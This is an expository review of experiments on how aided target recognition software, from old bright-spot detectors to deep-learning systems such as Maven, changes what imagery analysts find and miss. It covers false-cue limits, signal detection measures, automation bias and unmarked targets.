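# Experiments with machine-learning target recognition aids for imagery and video analysts

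## What an imagery analyst does and what a target recognition aid adds

Imagery analysts in military units and intelligence agencies search pictures from satellites, aircraft and drones, and report what they find and where. Many use software that marks likely targets. When a person makes the final decision, engineers call the arrangement aided target recognition. The detection and classification software itself is called automatic target recognition (ATR), whether or not anyone checks its output. *Review of current aided/automatic target acquisition technology for military target acquisition tasks* (Ratches, 2011) gives the final homing stage of a missile as an example where nobody checks it. Since about 1980, experimenters have measured how such aids change what people find and what they get wrong.

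The usual reason for having an aid is the volume of imagery. In 2022 the chief technology officer of Maxar, a satellite company, estimated that one analyst would need 85 years to review a single day of its imagery. The figure appears in *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank.

### Looking for a launcher

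In early 1995 the US Air Force flew an F-15 with an improved radar over three sites in Florida. At each site, crews had parked a Scud-B launcher, a long truck that carries and fires a ballistic missile, near two other vehicles. One was a German MAN truck, which the planners chose because it resembles the launcher in size, number of axles and engine position. The other was a Zil-131 communications van, which would probably accompany a launcher in the field.

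See, Davis and Kuperman (1997), in *Automatic Target Cueing and Operator Performance with Enhanced APG-70 Synthetic Aperture Radar Imagery*, used the radar images in an experiment with twelve volunteers at an Air Force base in Ohio. None had used radar operationally, though nine had taken part in earlier studies with similar images. Each image had 230,400 pixels and covered a square of ground about 600 metres on a side. At roughly four feet to the pixel, the launcher was about eleven pixels long and the MAN truck about seven. The experimenters told the volunteers to look for three bright spots close together and said that length was the best clue to which one was the launcher.

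Each volunteer clicked on the suspected launcher and rated their confidence from 1 to 6. A click within ten pixels of the launcher's centre counted as correct. Without any aid, the volunteers were right 95% of the time on open ground, 80% beside a line of trees and 63% among scattered pines and bushes. The average time for a correct answer rose from 3.2 seconds on open ground to 8.4 seconds among the pines. Vegetation made the task harder because it produces its own bright spots and shadows, even though no tree hid the vehicles.

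A working analyst has a harder job than the volunteers, who knew that every image held a launcher. An analyst must often conclude that a scene holds nothing of interest, and may also have little time. See and colleagues note that a Scud launcher can drive off within three to five minutes of firing.

The analyst must also say what the object is. Ratches describes four levels of increasing detail: detection, classification (tracked or wheeled), recognition (truck or tank) and identification (an American M1 tank or a Soviet T-72). The level an analyst must reach depends on who will use the report. Shelby Pierson, a former director for analysis at the US National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), says that "tank" is often enough for analysis, but that targeting may require telling a T-72 from a T-90. Pierson (2026) adds in *Sensing the Threat* that such fine labels are hard to keep current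 because adversaries modify their equipment.

What an analyst can see depends on the type of sensor. An optical image records reflected sunlight and looks like an ordinary photograph, so a viewer can use everyday knowledge of shape, colour and shadow. Optical sensors need daylight and a clear view.

A thermal infrared image records emitted heat, so it can be taken at night. Its bright and dark areas show differences in temperature, and the same truck can look different at noon and at midnight, after rain, or after its engine has been running. Ratches lists the unfamiliarity of such images to ordinary human vision as one reason false alarms are harder to deal with.

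Synthetic aperture radar sends out microwave pulses and combines the echoes it collects along its flight path into one detailed image. It works through cloud and in the dark, as Defense One (2025), a defence news outlet, explains. The image only loosely resembles a photograph. Metal surfaces and corners send back strong echoes, so a vehicle may appear as a small cluster of bright dots with no visible wheels or cab.

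### From image to box

A target recognition aid starts from the same image as the analyst. It first cleans up the image, for instance by reducing noise, then picks out candidate regions that might hold a target and scores each one. If a region scores above a threshold that a developer or user set beforehand, the aid marks it with a cue, usually a box drawn on the screen. The analyst then decides whether to accept the box, reject it or look somewhere else.

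Lowering the threshold makes the software box more of the targets, but also more things that are not targets. Engineers plot this trade-off as a receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve, with the share of targets detected on one axis and false alarms on the other. To draw one, they compare the software's boxes with the known positions of the targets and count detections and false alarms at each threshold. Ratches warns that the curve applies only to one combination of software, scene, training images and test images. A change in background or weather can produce a different curve.

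The Florida experiment used a constant-false-alarm-rate detector, an older type that flags statistically bright spots. In its common form, it compares each pixel with the average and standard deviation of brightness in the ground around it. A pixel with a value of 180, in surroundings that average 100 with a standard deviation of 20, scores 4 because it is four standard deviations above the average. A second routine groups neighbouring high-scoring pixels into regions.

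A third routine was meant to classify the regions, but its developers lacked the images to train it, so See and colleagues used the regions unclassified. The same threshold applied to all the flights and yielded between 0 and 51 regions per image. The experimenters boxed the four highest-scoring regions in each image. No step uses a description of a launcher, so a tree with a strong enough echo also gets a box, and the analyst can usually see why.

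To train a neural network, people outline and name the objects in a large set of images, and a training procedure repeatedly adjusts the network's internal weights to bring its output closer to those labels. The network learns the features that separate a launcher from a truck through this adjustment, without an engineer specifying them. The labelled images must include things that are not targets, and Pierson says that these negative examples often matter as much as the positive ones. NGA's page on its use of AI in geospatial intelligence, *GEOINT Artificial Intelligence*, lists a labelling effort worth more than $700 million.

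The trained network gives each object a box, a label and a score. On screen, its boxes may look exactly like the older detector's. But the network can make opaque errors, which are mistakes the analyst may be unable to explain from the image. If it puts a box on an empty patch of scrub, for example, the reason lies somewhere in its weights.

In 2026 such networks are widely used. Maven, a Pentagon programme that began in 2017, applies them to satellite images and drone video. Its detections reach users through several tools, including the Maven Smart System, a map-based platform for intelligence and targeting. According to CSIS, the platform marks a possible target with a yellow box, and analysts remain responsible for checking the label. Brett Markham, NGA's deputy director, told a House subcommittee in March that the agency's part of Maven had more than 30,000 active users and produced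 millions of detections. In *National Security Space Programs*, Markham (2026) also said that military commands reported finding objects of interest up to 80% faster in some cases, and that automated tools do about 30% of basic analytic work. He gave no rate of missed targets or false detections. Pierson, whose information runs to January 2026, says change has been slower inside the agencies, where analysts still scan imagery by hand and treat automation as advice. Both accounts can be true, since many of Maven's users work in military commands.

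### Counting the errors

For any single object, the aid's output and the truth can combine in four ways.

| | The aid places a cue | The aid places no cue |
|---|---|---|
| **Target** | Correct cue: the analyst should accept it | Unmarked target: the analyst must find it without help |
| **Not a target** | False cue: the analyst should reject it | Correct silence: the analyst should pass over it |

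An image can contain several of these at once. See and colleagues gave each volunteer 180 aided trials. In 60 of them, all four boxes marked background and none marked the launcher, so the volunteer had to reject every box and search the rest of the scene. In the other 120, one box marked the launcher, but another marked the MAN truck, which was a false cue even though the truck was a real vehicle of nearly the right shape. Reporting only the aid's average accuracy can hide the difference between these situations.

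Experimenters summarise the performance of the analyst, the aid, or the two working together with two rates. The hit rate is the share of targets reported as targets, and the false alarm rate is the share of non-targets reported as targets. Neither rate means much alone. For example, an analyst can reach a perfect hit rate by reporting everything as a target.

Signal detection theory, which psychologists first applied to perception, deals with this by splitting performance into two measures. Sensitivity, written d', tells how well the observer separates targets from non-targets. The criterion, c, tells how much evidence the observer wants before reporting one:

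d' = z(hit rate) − z(false alarm rate)

c = −½ [z(hit rate) + z(false alarm rate)]

Here z turns a proportion into a position on the normal curve, in standard deviations from the mean. A proportion of one half gives 0, larger proportions give positive values, and smaller ones give negative values.

A hypothetical aid marks 93.32% of launchers and 30.85% of everything else it scores, rates taken from a worked example in Stanislaw and Todorov's (1999) *Calculation of signal detection theory measures*. The z values are 1.50 and −0.50, so sensitivity, d', is 1.50 − (−0.50) = 2.00, and c is −½ (1.50 − 0.50) = −0.50. The negative c means that the aid leans towards marking things. Raising its threshold by one standard deviation lowers the hit rate to 69.15% and the false alarm rate to 6.68%. Sensitivity is still 2.00, but c rises to +0.50, which means that the aid is now cautious about marking things.

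The two settings feel very different to an analyst. Suppose a search area contains 1,000 candidate objects, 10 of which are launchers. The lenient setting marks about nine of the launchers and falsely marks about 305 other objects. The strict setting marks about seven launchers and falsely marks 66 other objects. Because launchers are rare, most marks are wrong at either setting, even though a d' of 2 is fairly good discrimination.

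Stanislaw and Todorov explain that d' is independent of the criterion only if the evidence from targets and from non-targets is normally distributed with equal spread, and they call the equal-spread assumption particularly suspect. A rate of exactly 0 or 1 has no finite z value, so researchers apply small corrections, which matter most when an experiment has few trials.

Nobody can count the non-targets in an image of a forest, so engineers often report false alarms per square kilometre or per square degree of view. Neither measure gives the false alarm rate used in the formula. See and colleagues took their d' values from tables for choosing one item among several. These values, including the unaided average of 1.8, depend on the assumption that the choice was only among the three vehicles, although the aid's boxes could also fall on vegetation.

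Sign conventions also vary. See and colleagues write d' in the reverse order, as the z for false alarms minus the z for hits. WISE's *Signal Detection*, a statistics tutorial, attributes the difference to which tail of the normal curve an author measures from, and d' is the same either way. The sign of c can mislead readers, because some authors drop the minus sign from the formula, and a negative value then means caution.

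### Automation bias

Both measures treat the observer as a single unit, so they don't show whether an analyst missed a launcher because it was hard to see or because the aid had not drawn a box around it. The second possibility is a form of automation bias, the tendency to follow an aid's output instead of searching and checking for oneself. Skitka, in *Automation*, a report to NASA on work with flight simulations, distinguishes two forms. In an omission error, a person fails to notice something because the aid did not flag it, as when an imagery analyst misses an unmarked target. In a commission error, a person follows the aid without checking it or despite contrary evidence, as when an analyst reports a false cue as a target.

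Skitka's experiment shows how to separate automation bias from plain inattention. Eighty students used a joystick to keep a symbol on a moving target while watching gauges and a map. Only one group had an automated monitor that told them when to respond. They knew that the monitor could fail and that the gauges were always right. On six of the 100 events the monitor gave no prompt, so both groups had the same task and information. On average, the students with the monitor missed 2.44 of these six events, while those without it missed 0.18.

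On six other events, the monitor gave instructions that the gauges or the map contradicted, and students followed an average of 3.92 of them. Even so, the group with the monitor did better over all 100 events, with 88.7 correct responses against 83.7 for the group without it. An aid can therefore cause new errors even when it raises the total score.

Trained analysts have far more experience than students at a simulator, but that experience may not protect them much from automation bias. According to the review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, the bias affects both novices and experts, and neither training nor instructions prevent it. Pierson wants agencies to make machine detection the default and manual scanning the exception. Under that policy, there would often be no manual scan to catch a target the machine missed.

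### Mock aids, working aids and the main question

Skitka chose in advance when the monitor would fail, and many imagery experiments similarly use a mock aid whose right and wrong outputs the experimenter sets. See and colleagues describe a study in which Weisgerber and Savage (1990) asked people to identify ships in infrared images with advice that was correct 50%, 70% or 90% of the time. Entin, Entin and Serfaty (1996) showed black silhouettes against a distorted background, with an aid that marked 90% of the targets and either 10% or 40% of the other objects. A mock aid lets an experimenter change one kind of error and hold the rest constant, but its errors may not fall where a real aid's would.

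A working aid makes its own errors, which tend to cluster in particular places, such as along a bright line of trees. This is closer to what an analyst encounters on the job, but it makes it harder to tell whether the aid's error or the image's difficulty affected the analyst's performance, because images the aid gets wrong may also be hard for people. The Florida experiment combines features of both types. Its boxes came from a real detector, but the experimenters chose the images so that the launcher was unmarked in exactly one third of them.

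The earlier experiments that See and colleagues review all date from 1980 to 1997, well before deep learning, the training of neural networks with many layers, became the standard method for object detection. In these experiments, people used aids with invented errors or real detectors whose mistakes a person could often understand by looking at the picture. The main question is whether the findings still hold for deep-learning detectors, whose errors are hard to explain and differ from the ones people make.

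## How often an aid can be wrong and still help

When targets are rare, most of the boxes a target recognition aid draws will be wrong, even with a reasonable threshold. From 1980 onwards, experimenters tried to find out how many wrong boxes an aid can draw before it stops helping people.

### The price of one more target

Suppose an analyst has 1,000 image tiles, of which 10 contain a target. The aid has a hit rate of 90% and a false alarm rate of 5%, so it cues 9 of the 10 target tiles and about 50 of the other 990. Out of some 59 cues, 9 are right, or about 15%. For a share p of tiles with a target, a hit rate H and a false alarm rate F, the general formula is:

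share of cues that are right = pH ÷ [pH + (1 − p)F]

Computer scientists call this share precision and the hit rate recall. Precision depends heavily on how common the targets are. If 100 of the 1,000 tiles contained a target, the same aid would produce 90 correct cues and 45 false ones, so two thirds of its cues would be right. An aid can therefore have high precision in a test full of targets and much lower precision over countryside with few, even if its hit rate and false alarm rate are the same in both places.

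The aid in the example has a sensitivity, d', of 2.93. If only the threshold moves, and the evidence from targets and non-targets is normally distributed with equal spread, the results look like this:

| Threshold | Targets cued, out of 10 | False cues, out of 990 | Share of cues that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 7.3 | 10 | 42% |
| Middle | 9.0 | 50 | 15% |
| Lenient | 9.8 | 190 | 5% |

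Moving from the strict threshold to the middle one adds about 23 false cues for each extra target marked. Moving from the middle one to the lenient one adds about 175, because only one target in ten is still unmarked and the aid has to cue many empty tiles to reach those targets.

Whether 175 false alarms are too many depends on the job. At five seconds each, they take about 15 minutes to dismiss. That delay hardly matters in a week-long survey of airfields, but a missile crew that drives off within five minutes of firing would have left well before the analyst finished.

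### Early attempts to find a limit

Most early experimenters counted false cues per image. In a study described in a review by See and colleagues, Fulkerson (1980) had observers search radar images for one type of target at a time: missile sites, depots, convoys or armoured battalions. The aid always marked the real target, along with one, four or eight other places. Observers were significantly faster and more accurate than without the aid only when there was one false cue. Their results with four false cues did not differ significantly from their results with one, and Fulkerson concluded that an aid could produce up to four per image and still help. This is weak evidence for a limit of exactly four, because the results with four were not significantly better than those without the aid either.

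Jauer and colleagues (1986) got a less favorable result in a simulation of radar missions. Operators working manually designated the right target with a probability of 0.67. The probability was the same with an aid that added three false cues per image. It rose to 0.90 with one false cue and 0.93 with none, but the difference between those two was not significant. Jauer and colleagues advised designers to aim for at most one false cue per screen.

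Three false cues wiped out the benefit in one experiment, while Fulkerson would have allowed four. The number of false cues is a limited guide, partly because it doesn't show what the cues are on. In See and colleagues' own experiment with the radar images from Florida, volunteers beat their unaided score with three false cues in the image, but only when two of the three were on the launcher's companion vehicles.

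In three studies at the US Naval Weapons Center, people had to choose which of seven classes a ship in an infrared image belonged to, and an aid suggested an answer. The aid drew no boxes, so the experimenters varied how often its suggestion was right. Weisgerber and Savage (1990) gave each participant 126 images with advice and 126 without. Advice that was right only 50% of the time raised accuracy at every distance to the ship, and advice that was right 90% of the time raised it most.

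Kibbe and Weisgerber (1991) repeated the task with a limit of two to eight seconds per image. Only the 70% and 90% aids did significantly better than no aid. The time limit made no difference to accuracy, and the best aid saved about 0.3 seconds. Adams (1991) distorted the images and gave advice that was correct 60% or 90% of the time. Both levels helped, and the gain was largest when the aid was accurate and the image was badly distorted.

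The ship studies thus disagree about whether an aid that is right half the time is worth having. A random guess among seven classes is right only 14% of the time, so even the worst of these aids provided a good deal of information. An aid that draws boxes on a radar image is not choosing from a list of classes in this way, so a limit taken from ship naming may not apply to it.

The silhouette experiment by Entin, Entin and Serfaty (1996) comes closer to target search. Each scene held seven to ten objects, about half of them targets, and the aid marked 90% of the targets and either 10% or 40% of the other objects. People did better with either aid than with none, and best with the more accurate one. Because targets were so common, about 69% of the objects that the less accurate aid marked were targets. With 10 targets in 1,000 tiles, an aid with the same hit and false alarm rates would be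 right about 2% of the time when it marked a tile. The finding that a 40% false alarm rate is tolerable therefore holds for scenes where targets are common and should not be applied to searches where they are rare.

The effect on speed varied too. Fulkerson's observers got faster with the best aid. In a follow-up to the silhouette experiment, Entin and Entin (1997) found that people were more accurate with an aid but took about 25% longer to decide. See and colleagues suggest that people may have spent the extra time calling up the supporting information the aid offered for each object.

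In *User acceptance of intelligent avionics*, Becker, Hayes and Gorman (1991) asked observers to rate an aid's tactical value, whereas the experiments above measured what people found or named. The observers looked at infrared images on which the aid had marked possible targets, gave their rating and then saw where the targets really were. There were 16 versions of the aid, with hit rates from 30% to 90% and between 0.167 and 1.5 false cues per square degree of scene. According to See and colleagues, none was rated much above 60 out of 100. The only two rated above 50 had hit rates of 70% and 90% and the lowest level of false cues, at most one per display. In a second experiment, reducing the false cues further did not raise the ratings.

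Such ratings help predict whether crews will switch an aid off. They are weaker evidence of how many targets crews would find with it, because Becker's observers did not have to find any. People may not prefer the aid that helps them most. In Fulkerson's study, participants said that they were most comfortable with a moderate number of false cues and that too few made them uneasy, but they improved significantly only with the fewest.

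From this mixed set, See and colleagues drew the rule of thumb that people do best with an aid that has a hit rate of at least 70% and makes no more than four false cues per image. The 70% comes partly from ratings and partly from advice on naming ships, and the limit of four comes from Fulkerson, whose aid never missed a target. Becker and colleagues were the only ones in the review to vary hit rate and false cues independently, and they collected ratings. The rule is a reasonable summary of what people had tried by 1997, but no experiment in the review tested it as a whole.

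### Twelve helicopter crew members in a simulator

*Aided Targeting System Simulation Evaluation* (De Maio and Becker, 1994), a study outside that review, varied both and measured the results. It put twelve Army aviators with experience of the AH-64 Apache attack helicopter in a simulator at NASA's Ames Research Center. On each run, the helicopter rose from behind cover to face an area 45 degrees wide and 6 degrees high, which contained up to 14 vehicles along with rocks, dead trees, wrecks and cows. The aviator had to send a list of the real targets.

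In the manual condition, the aviator steered the infrared sensor over the area. In the aided conditions, the system scanned the area, the helicopter dropped back behind cover, and the aviator reviewed the detections. The aid was simulated, and a random draw determined what it marked. It marked 60% of the vehicles at the strict threshold and 90% at the lenient one. A version that combined infrared with radar averaged 0.6 false cues per scan at the strict threshold and 4.5 at the lenient one. A less sensitive version with infrared alone averaged 3.6 and 19.8.

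Nearly 20 false cues is about five times what the rule of thumb allows, but accuracy barely changed. Across all conditions, the aviators missed 42 of 3,095 targets, with no difference between the systems. However, the simulated infrared picture was ideal, and the aviators found more than 98% of targets even without help, so an aid could hardly have improved accuracy.

False cues slowed the aviators down instead. At the lenient threshold, they handled each detection faster on average, because dismissing a rock is quicker than labelling a tank, but they had so many more detections that the whole job took longer. With the more sensitive aid, they finished the list over 50 seconds sooner than they did manually, a saving of about 20%. The infrared-only aid saved no time on the list.

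Much of the delay came from the screen design. The display showed the 18 highest-ranked detections as small pictures, six at a time, and the aviator could accept or reject each with a touch. To reach any others, the aviator had to step through the sensor's 92 frames. A lenient threshold produced more than 18 detections, so some could be reached only by this slower method.

But it reduced the number of targets the aviator never saw. More than half the targets missed with the aids had never appeared on the screen, because the system had not marked them and the aviator had not opened the right frame. De Maio and Becker recommended improving the display before tuning the threshold.

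The aids also shortened the helicopter's exposure to the enemy, which error counts don't measure. The helicopter was in view for an average of 258 seconds when the aviator searched manually, against 37 to 61 seconds with an aid, because the aviator could check the detections from behind cover. A crew might well accept 20 false cues in exchange for less time in view.

The experiment gives a further reason to distrust limits expressed per image. Its noisiest aid made 19.8 false cues over 270 square degrees, or about 0.07 per square degree. This aid far exceeds one published limit per image, but its rate per square degree is less than half the cut-off that Becker, Hayes and Gorman set.

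The aviators seldom listed a rock or a cow as a target. Most of their false reports were of wrecked vehicles, the objects that looked most like targets. An Air Force experiment that included no aid bears on whether false cues do harm because they mark look-alikes. In *Effects of TEL Confusers on Operator Target Acquisition Performance with SAR Imagery*, See, Schneider and Kuperman (1998) showed ten operators 1,560 simulated radar images containing between zero and four M-548 cargo trucks. The operators had to decide whether a missile launcher was present and, if so, where.

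The number of trucks made no difference to hits, false alarms, sensitivity, criterion or confidence. Operators were slower when there were two or three trucks, but no less accurate. See and colleagues suspect that the truck's radar return was too unlike the launcher's to be mistaken for it. If so, the result covers only easy false cues, which a person can correctly rule out with a second look. A network that has learned to separate launchers from trucks may fail mainly on trucks that resemble launchers, and its false cues would then take longer to check than these did.

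### Zealous and restrained detectors

In the best modern test of the same choice, Xu, Lien and Höllerer (2023) asked 78 professional video annotators to draw boxes around faces so that software could blur them (*Comparing Zealous and Restrained AI Recommendations in a Real-World Human-AI Collaboration Task*). A face missed in even one frame can reveal who someone is, so misses are the more serious error.

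The annotators worked in three groups of 26 on the same 24 videos, each 30 seconds long and filmed with a wearable camera. One group had no AI aid. The second started from boxes drawn by a "restrained" AI, which kept only detections scoring at least 0.8 out of 1. The third started from boxes drawn by a "zealous" AI, which kept any detection scoring at least 0.01. Both AIs used the same neural network to find faces.

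The two aids differed in their trackers as well as their thresholds. A tracker is a program that links the boxes on one face from frame to frame. The restrained aid used a standard tracker, while the zealous one used a new tracker that Xu and colleagues designed to handle large numbers of doubtful detections. It reduced each cluster of overlapping boxes to one box and deleted any track shorter than ten frames. Some of the zealous aid's advantage may therefore come from its tracker rather than its threshold, but the experiment did not separate the two effects.

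The researchers scored the boxes with F1, a common summary of precision (P) and recall (R), equal to 2PR ÷ (P + R).

| Group | Aid's boxes before checking (F1) | Final boxes (F1) | Hours per video |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI aid | – | 94.5% | 1.05 |
| Restrained aid | 93.4% | 96.9% | 0.91 |
| Zealous aid | 90.9% | 96.8% | 0.73 |

The zealous aid started out worse, but its group ended level with the restrained group in 20% less time and had significantly higher recall, the measure that matters most for privacy. The time savings came from the busier scenes, and all three groups were equally fast on videos with about one face at a time. The times are somewhat approximate, since the researchers discarded about 15% of them, largely because the timer kept running when people left a task open or restarted when they came back.

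Xu and colleagues attribute the result to the work each correction takes. An annotator can delete a false track with two clicks, but adding a missed face requires drawing a box and adjusting it over many frames. It therefore makes sense to have the software draw the boxes and the annotator delete the false tracks.

Everyone then annotated another 12 videos with no AI aid. Those who had worked with the zealous aid were as fast as those who had never had one. Those who had worked with the restrained aid were slower than both other groups, mainly because their novices were slower on crowded videos. They also had lower recall than the zealous group, mainly because of their veterans. After two or three weeks of looking at videos in which the aid had left faces unmarked, they may have come to see that as acceptable. Some members of the zealous group also now had noticeably low recall on the crowded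 videos.

In several ways this is the evidence an imagery agency would want, because professionals used a real deep-learning detector for weeks. But some of the differences between their task and target search are directly relevant to the result.

The zealous aid was far more accurate than its name suggests. Its F1 of 90.9% means that at least 83% of its boxes were right, compared with 15% in the example with 1,000 tiles. The experiment compared two good detectors, one of which drew slightly more boxes, on videos that nearly always contained something to find, and the annotators never had to check dozens of false boxes for each true one.

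They also didn't need expertise to reject a false box. Anyone can see at once that a lampshade is not a face, even if nobody can explain why the network labeled it as one. But an analyst checking a smudge on a radar image may have to compare earlier images or ask a colleague.

A miss also had different consequences in face annotation. Annotators spent much of their time drawing boxes around faces that were in plain sight. An analyst can mark a launcher in a moment, but spotting it is hard. A lenient aid could still help by directing attention to a target that the analyst would have overlooked, but the time savings in face annotation are a poor guide to how large that help would be. Xu and colleagues warn that a task in which false boxes are harder to correct could call for the opposite setting.

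### When extra false cues stop paying

Gastelum, Matzen and colleagues at Sandia National Laboratories, a US nuclear weapons laboratory, nevertheless give similar advice for work much closer to target search. They study software for nuclear safeguards, the inspections and monitoring that check whether countries use nuclear material only for peaceful purposes. Their paper, *Cognitive Impacts of Computer Vision-Based Decision Support*, recommends setting thresholds so that an aid leaves fewer targets unmarked but makes more false cues.

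They reason that a person can check a false cue by looking inside the box, but has to search the whole image to find an unmarked target, which people with an aid often fail to do. They also expect an organisation to catch false cues later, because an analyst who thinks they have found something will usually show it to someone more senior, while nobody asks for a second opinion on an image that seems empty. They set a lower bar for an aid's accuracy than the old rule of thumb, because they found in letter-search experiments that even an aid that was right on half the images improved people's overall accuracy.

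Gastelum and colleagues partly acknowledge the limits of this advice. Users may start to ignore an aid that gives too many false cues. Novices are vulnerable to both kinds of error because they cannot always tell whether a boxed object is a target. The researchers also list how often targets appear among the things to consider before using an aid, but they don't say how rare targets must be before the advice changes.

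With one target in every 100 tiles, moving from the middle threshold to the lenient one added 175 false cues for each extra target found. With one in every 1,000, it would add almost 1,800. Checking those at five seconds each would take about two and a half hours, not counting the senior colleague's time.

A more lenient threshold also produces more false reports. If analysts accept 5% of false cues, the original 1,000 tiles would yield two or three false reports at the middle threshold and nine or ten at the lenient one, about as many as there are real targets. The analysts would find at most one more real target at the lenient threshold. That is a bad trade if a report can lead to an air strike, but it may be a good one if the report leads to another satellite pass.

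The argument for a lenient threshold is strongest when nobody looks at the tiles without cues, because even skilled analysts then cannot find the targets the aid missed. In the example, the middle threshold would miss one target in ten, and the lenient one would miss one in fifty. If analysts also search the rest of the imagery, they can find some of those targets themselves, so there is less reason to accept the extra false cues.

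## Why analysts miss targets the aid leaves unmarked

In the example with 1,000 tiles, the middle threshold leaves about 941 tiles without a cue, and one of them contains a target. Checking all 941 at five seconds each would take almost 80 minutes. An analyst who skips them saves that time and is wrong about only one tile.

The absence of a cue is therefore real evidence that a tile is empty. For a share p of tiles with a target, a hit rate H and a false alarm rate F:

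share of uncued tiles that hold a target = p(1 − H) ÷ [p(1 − H) + (1 − p)(1 − F)]

In the example, about 0.1% of the uncued tiles contain a target, compared with 1% of all the tiles before the aid ran. Spending less effort on the uncued tiles therefore makes sense, but an analyst with an aid may find fewer of the targets in them than the same analyst would have found without it.

A cue can make analysts miss unmarked targets because it draws their eyes to one place before they search the rest of the image. If the cued object is a target, they may report it and move on without finishing the search. If an image has no cue, they may expect to find nothing and give up sooner, or dismiss a faint shape that they would otherwise have examined.

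People are strongly drawn to follow a cue, and an accurate one helps them. In *Visual Search in Augmented Reality*, Warden, Wickens and colleagues had people search a room for one particular object among 32 built from toy blocks. An arrow shown in a headset cut the average search time from 10.2 seconds to 4.9 and the error rate from 18.8% to 7.3%. The arrow was always right, so people lost nothing by following it. The experiments below show what happens when the aid fails to mark a target. None of them tracked eye movements, so the evidence on how people searched comes mainly from how long they took.

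### A launcher in every image

In the experiment with radar images from Florida, the twelve volunteers saw each of 180 images twice, once with four boxes and once without. The two versions came in separate blocks, and the experimenters balanced their order across volunteers. With the boxes on screen, volunteers could still click anywhere in the image and could switch the boxes off with a button.

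The volunteers located the launcher in 79% of the images both with and without the boxes, and a correct answer took about 5.5 seconds either way. Only their confidence changed, so it was a misleading measure of whether the aid worked. It rose from an average of 4.1 out of 6 without boxes to 4.4 with them. Among the pines, it rose from 3.1 to 3.8, although accuracy was 63% without boxes and 62% with them.

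See and colleagues then split the aided images by what the boxes marked, and large differences appeared.

| Share of launchers located | Open ground | Tree line | Pines and bushes | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No boxes (all images) | 95% | 80% | 63% | 79% |
| Four boxes, none on a vehicle | 100% | 61% | 51% | 71% |
| Boxes on the launcher and the MAN truck | 95% | 91% | 53% | 80% |
| Boxes on all three vehicles | 86% | 96% | 82% | 88% |

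The drop from 79% to 71% is statistically significant. See and colleagues concluded that people do worse when every box is wrong than when they have no aid.

The conclusion may be right, but the comparison is weak evidence for it. The researchers added the comparison only after seeing their first results. A bigger problem is that the 79% covers all 180 images, while the 71% covers only the 60 in which the detector put no box on a vehicle. The detector ranks spots by brightness, so a launcher with a weak echo among bright trees is likely to go unmarked, and people are likely to have trouble with it too. Volunteers also saw those 60 images without boxes, so a fair test would compare their scores on those images with and without boxes.

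If the boxes had no effect on accuracy and the three sets of images differed only in difficulty, the volunteers' unaided scores on the sets would also have been 71%, 80% and 88%, which average just under 80%. Their actual unaided score was 79%. The totals for each site were also close, at 94%, 83% and 62% with boxes and 95%, 80% and 63% without. But the totals would look the same if bad boxes did harm and good boxes helped by the same amount, so the published averages fit both explanations.

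On open ground, every volunteer found the launcher in every image even when all four boxes marked bare background, so people can evidently ignore wrong boxes when the target stands out. Sensitivity (d') also gives weaker evidence than accuracy that wrong boxes do harm. It averaged 1.6 when the boxes marked no vehicle and 1.8 without boxes, a difference that was not significant.

The volunteers also did not cut their search short. When no box marked a vehicle, their correct answers took 8.3 seconds on average. Among the pines they took 14.5 seconds, compared with 8 to 9 seconds without boxes. Because every image held a launcher, volunteers who rejected all four boxes knew to look elsewhere. The experiment therefore left out what is probably the main reason for missing an unmarked target, which is concluding that the scene is empty. The bad boxes may have slowed the volunteers by making them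 check the wrong places first, although harder images would also have slowed them down.

Among the pines, when the boxes marked both the launcher and the MAN truck, volunteers were right 53% of the time, about what they would have scored by picking one of the two boxes at random, yet they rated their confidence at 4.3. Without boxes, they had been right 63% of the time at this site and rated their confidence at only 3.1. Harder images might explain the lower accuracy, but they should have made volunteers less confident.

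### A more important target beside a marked one

An image can contain more than one thing worth reporting, and the aid may mark only the less important one. Yeh, Wickens and Seagull (1998), in *Effects of Frame of Reference and Viewing Condition on Attentional Issues*, tested this situation with eight Army personnel and eight civilians from the University of Illinois. Each participant sat in a small room with hilly terrain projected on the walls and wore glasses that imitated a helmet-mounted display.

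On each trial, the participants, who were soldiers and civilians, had to find a camouflaged tank, a soldier or a land mine. An arrow on the display pointed toward every tank and turned into a marker once the tank came into view. The display also cued half the mines but never the target soldiers. Participants found the cued mines much faster than the uncued ones, with no significant difference in accuracy. Military and civilian participants benefited equally.

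On one trial in ten, the scene also held a nuclear device, always within 15 degrees of a tank or a soldier. The experimenters drew it with more contrast than the other targets and had told participants that it took precedence over everything else, but the aid never marked it. Participants found nearly all the tanks and soldiers. They found the device 72% of the time when it lay near an unmarked soldier, but only 53% when it lay near a marked tank.

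The drop of 19 percentage points is large, but it depends partly on the rules of the task. Participants could report only one object per trial, and the scene then went dark, so anyone who followed the arrow and reported the tank had no further chance to see the device. Someone looking for an unmarked soldier had to scan more of the terrain and was more likely to come across the device. The response times fit this account, because participants who found the device near a marked tank did so slightly sooner than others found the tank. The 53% therefore measures how often people noticed the device before they found the tank. Analysts can keep looking after they report a tank, but the experiment didn't measure how many would.

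The cue may not account for the whole gap, because tanks always had a cue, soldiers never did, and the two also look different. Warden and colleagues, reviewing this and later studies by the same group, point to clutter, since symbols drawn over a scene can make small unmarked targets near them harder to see. Boxes on a satellite image could have the same effect.

Clutter is unlikely to be the full explanation, though. In *Attention and Trust Biases in the Design of Augmented Reality Displays*, Yeh (2000) found that people noticed more of the unexpected targets near a marked object when the cues were only partly reliable. An unreliable cueing arrow takes up as much of the display as a reliable one, so the difference must lie in how people used it. People who doubt a cue have more reason to look around.

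This situation is common in imagery work. A network may put no box on a type of object that was missing from its training images, however important the object is, and that object may well be near vehicles that do get boxes.

### Letters on a cloudy background

In both experiments, the unmarked targets may have been harder to find for reasons other than the missing cue. Matzen, Gastelum and colleagues (2024) avoided this problem in *Effects of machine learning errors on human decision-making* by using a mock aid and matched images. Their five experiments, run online from Sandia National Laboratories, provide the most detailed evidence on unmarked targets, although the targets were letters.

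Each image showed ten grey letters on a cloudy background. Participants decided whether one of the letters was a T with a perfectly centred crossbar. The rest had off-centre crossbars and looked a little like an L. Some letters stood out less than others, so the researchers placed targets and non-targets of the same shade at the same spots in different images, which ensured that the targets the aid missed were no fainter than the ones it marked. Each participant judged 120 images, of which 72 contained a target, and received no feedback.

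In the first experiment, 37 people worked without an aid. They found about 74% of the targets and judged 80% of all images correctly. They spent longer on targets they missed than on targets they found, because they kept searching until they gave up.

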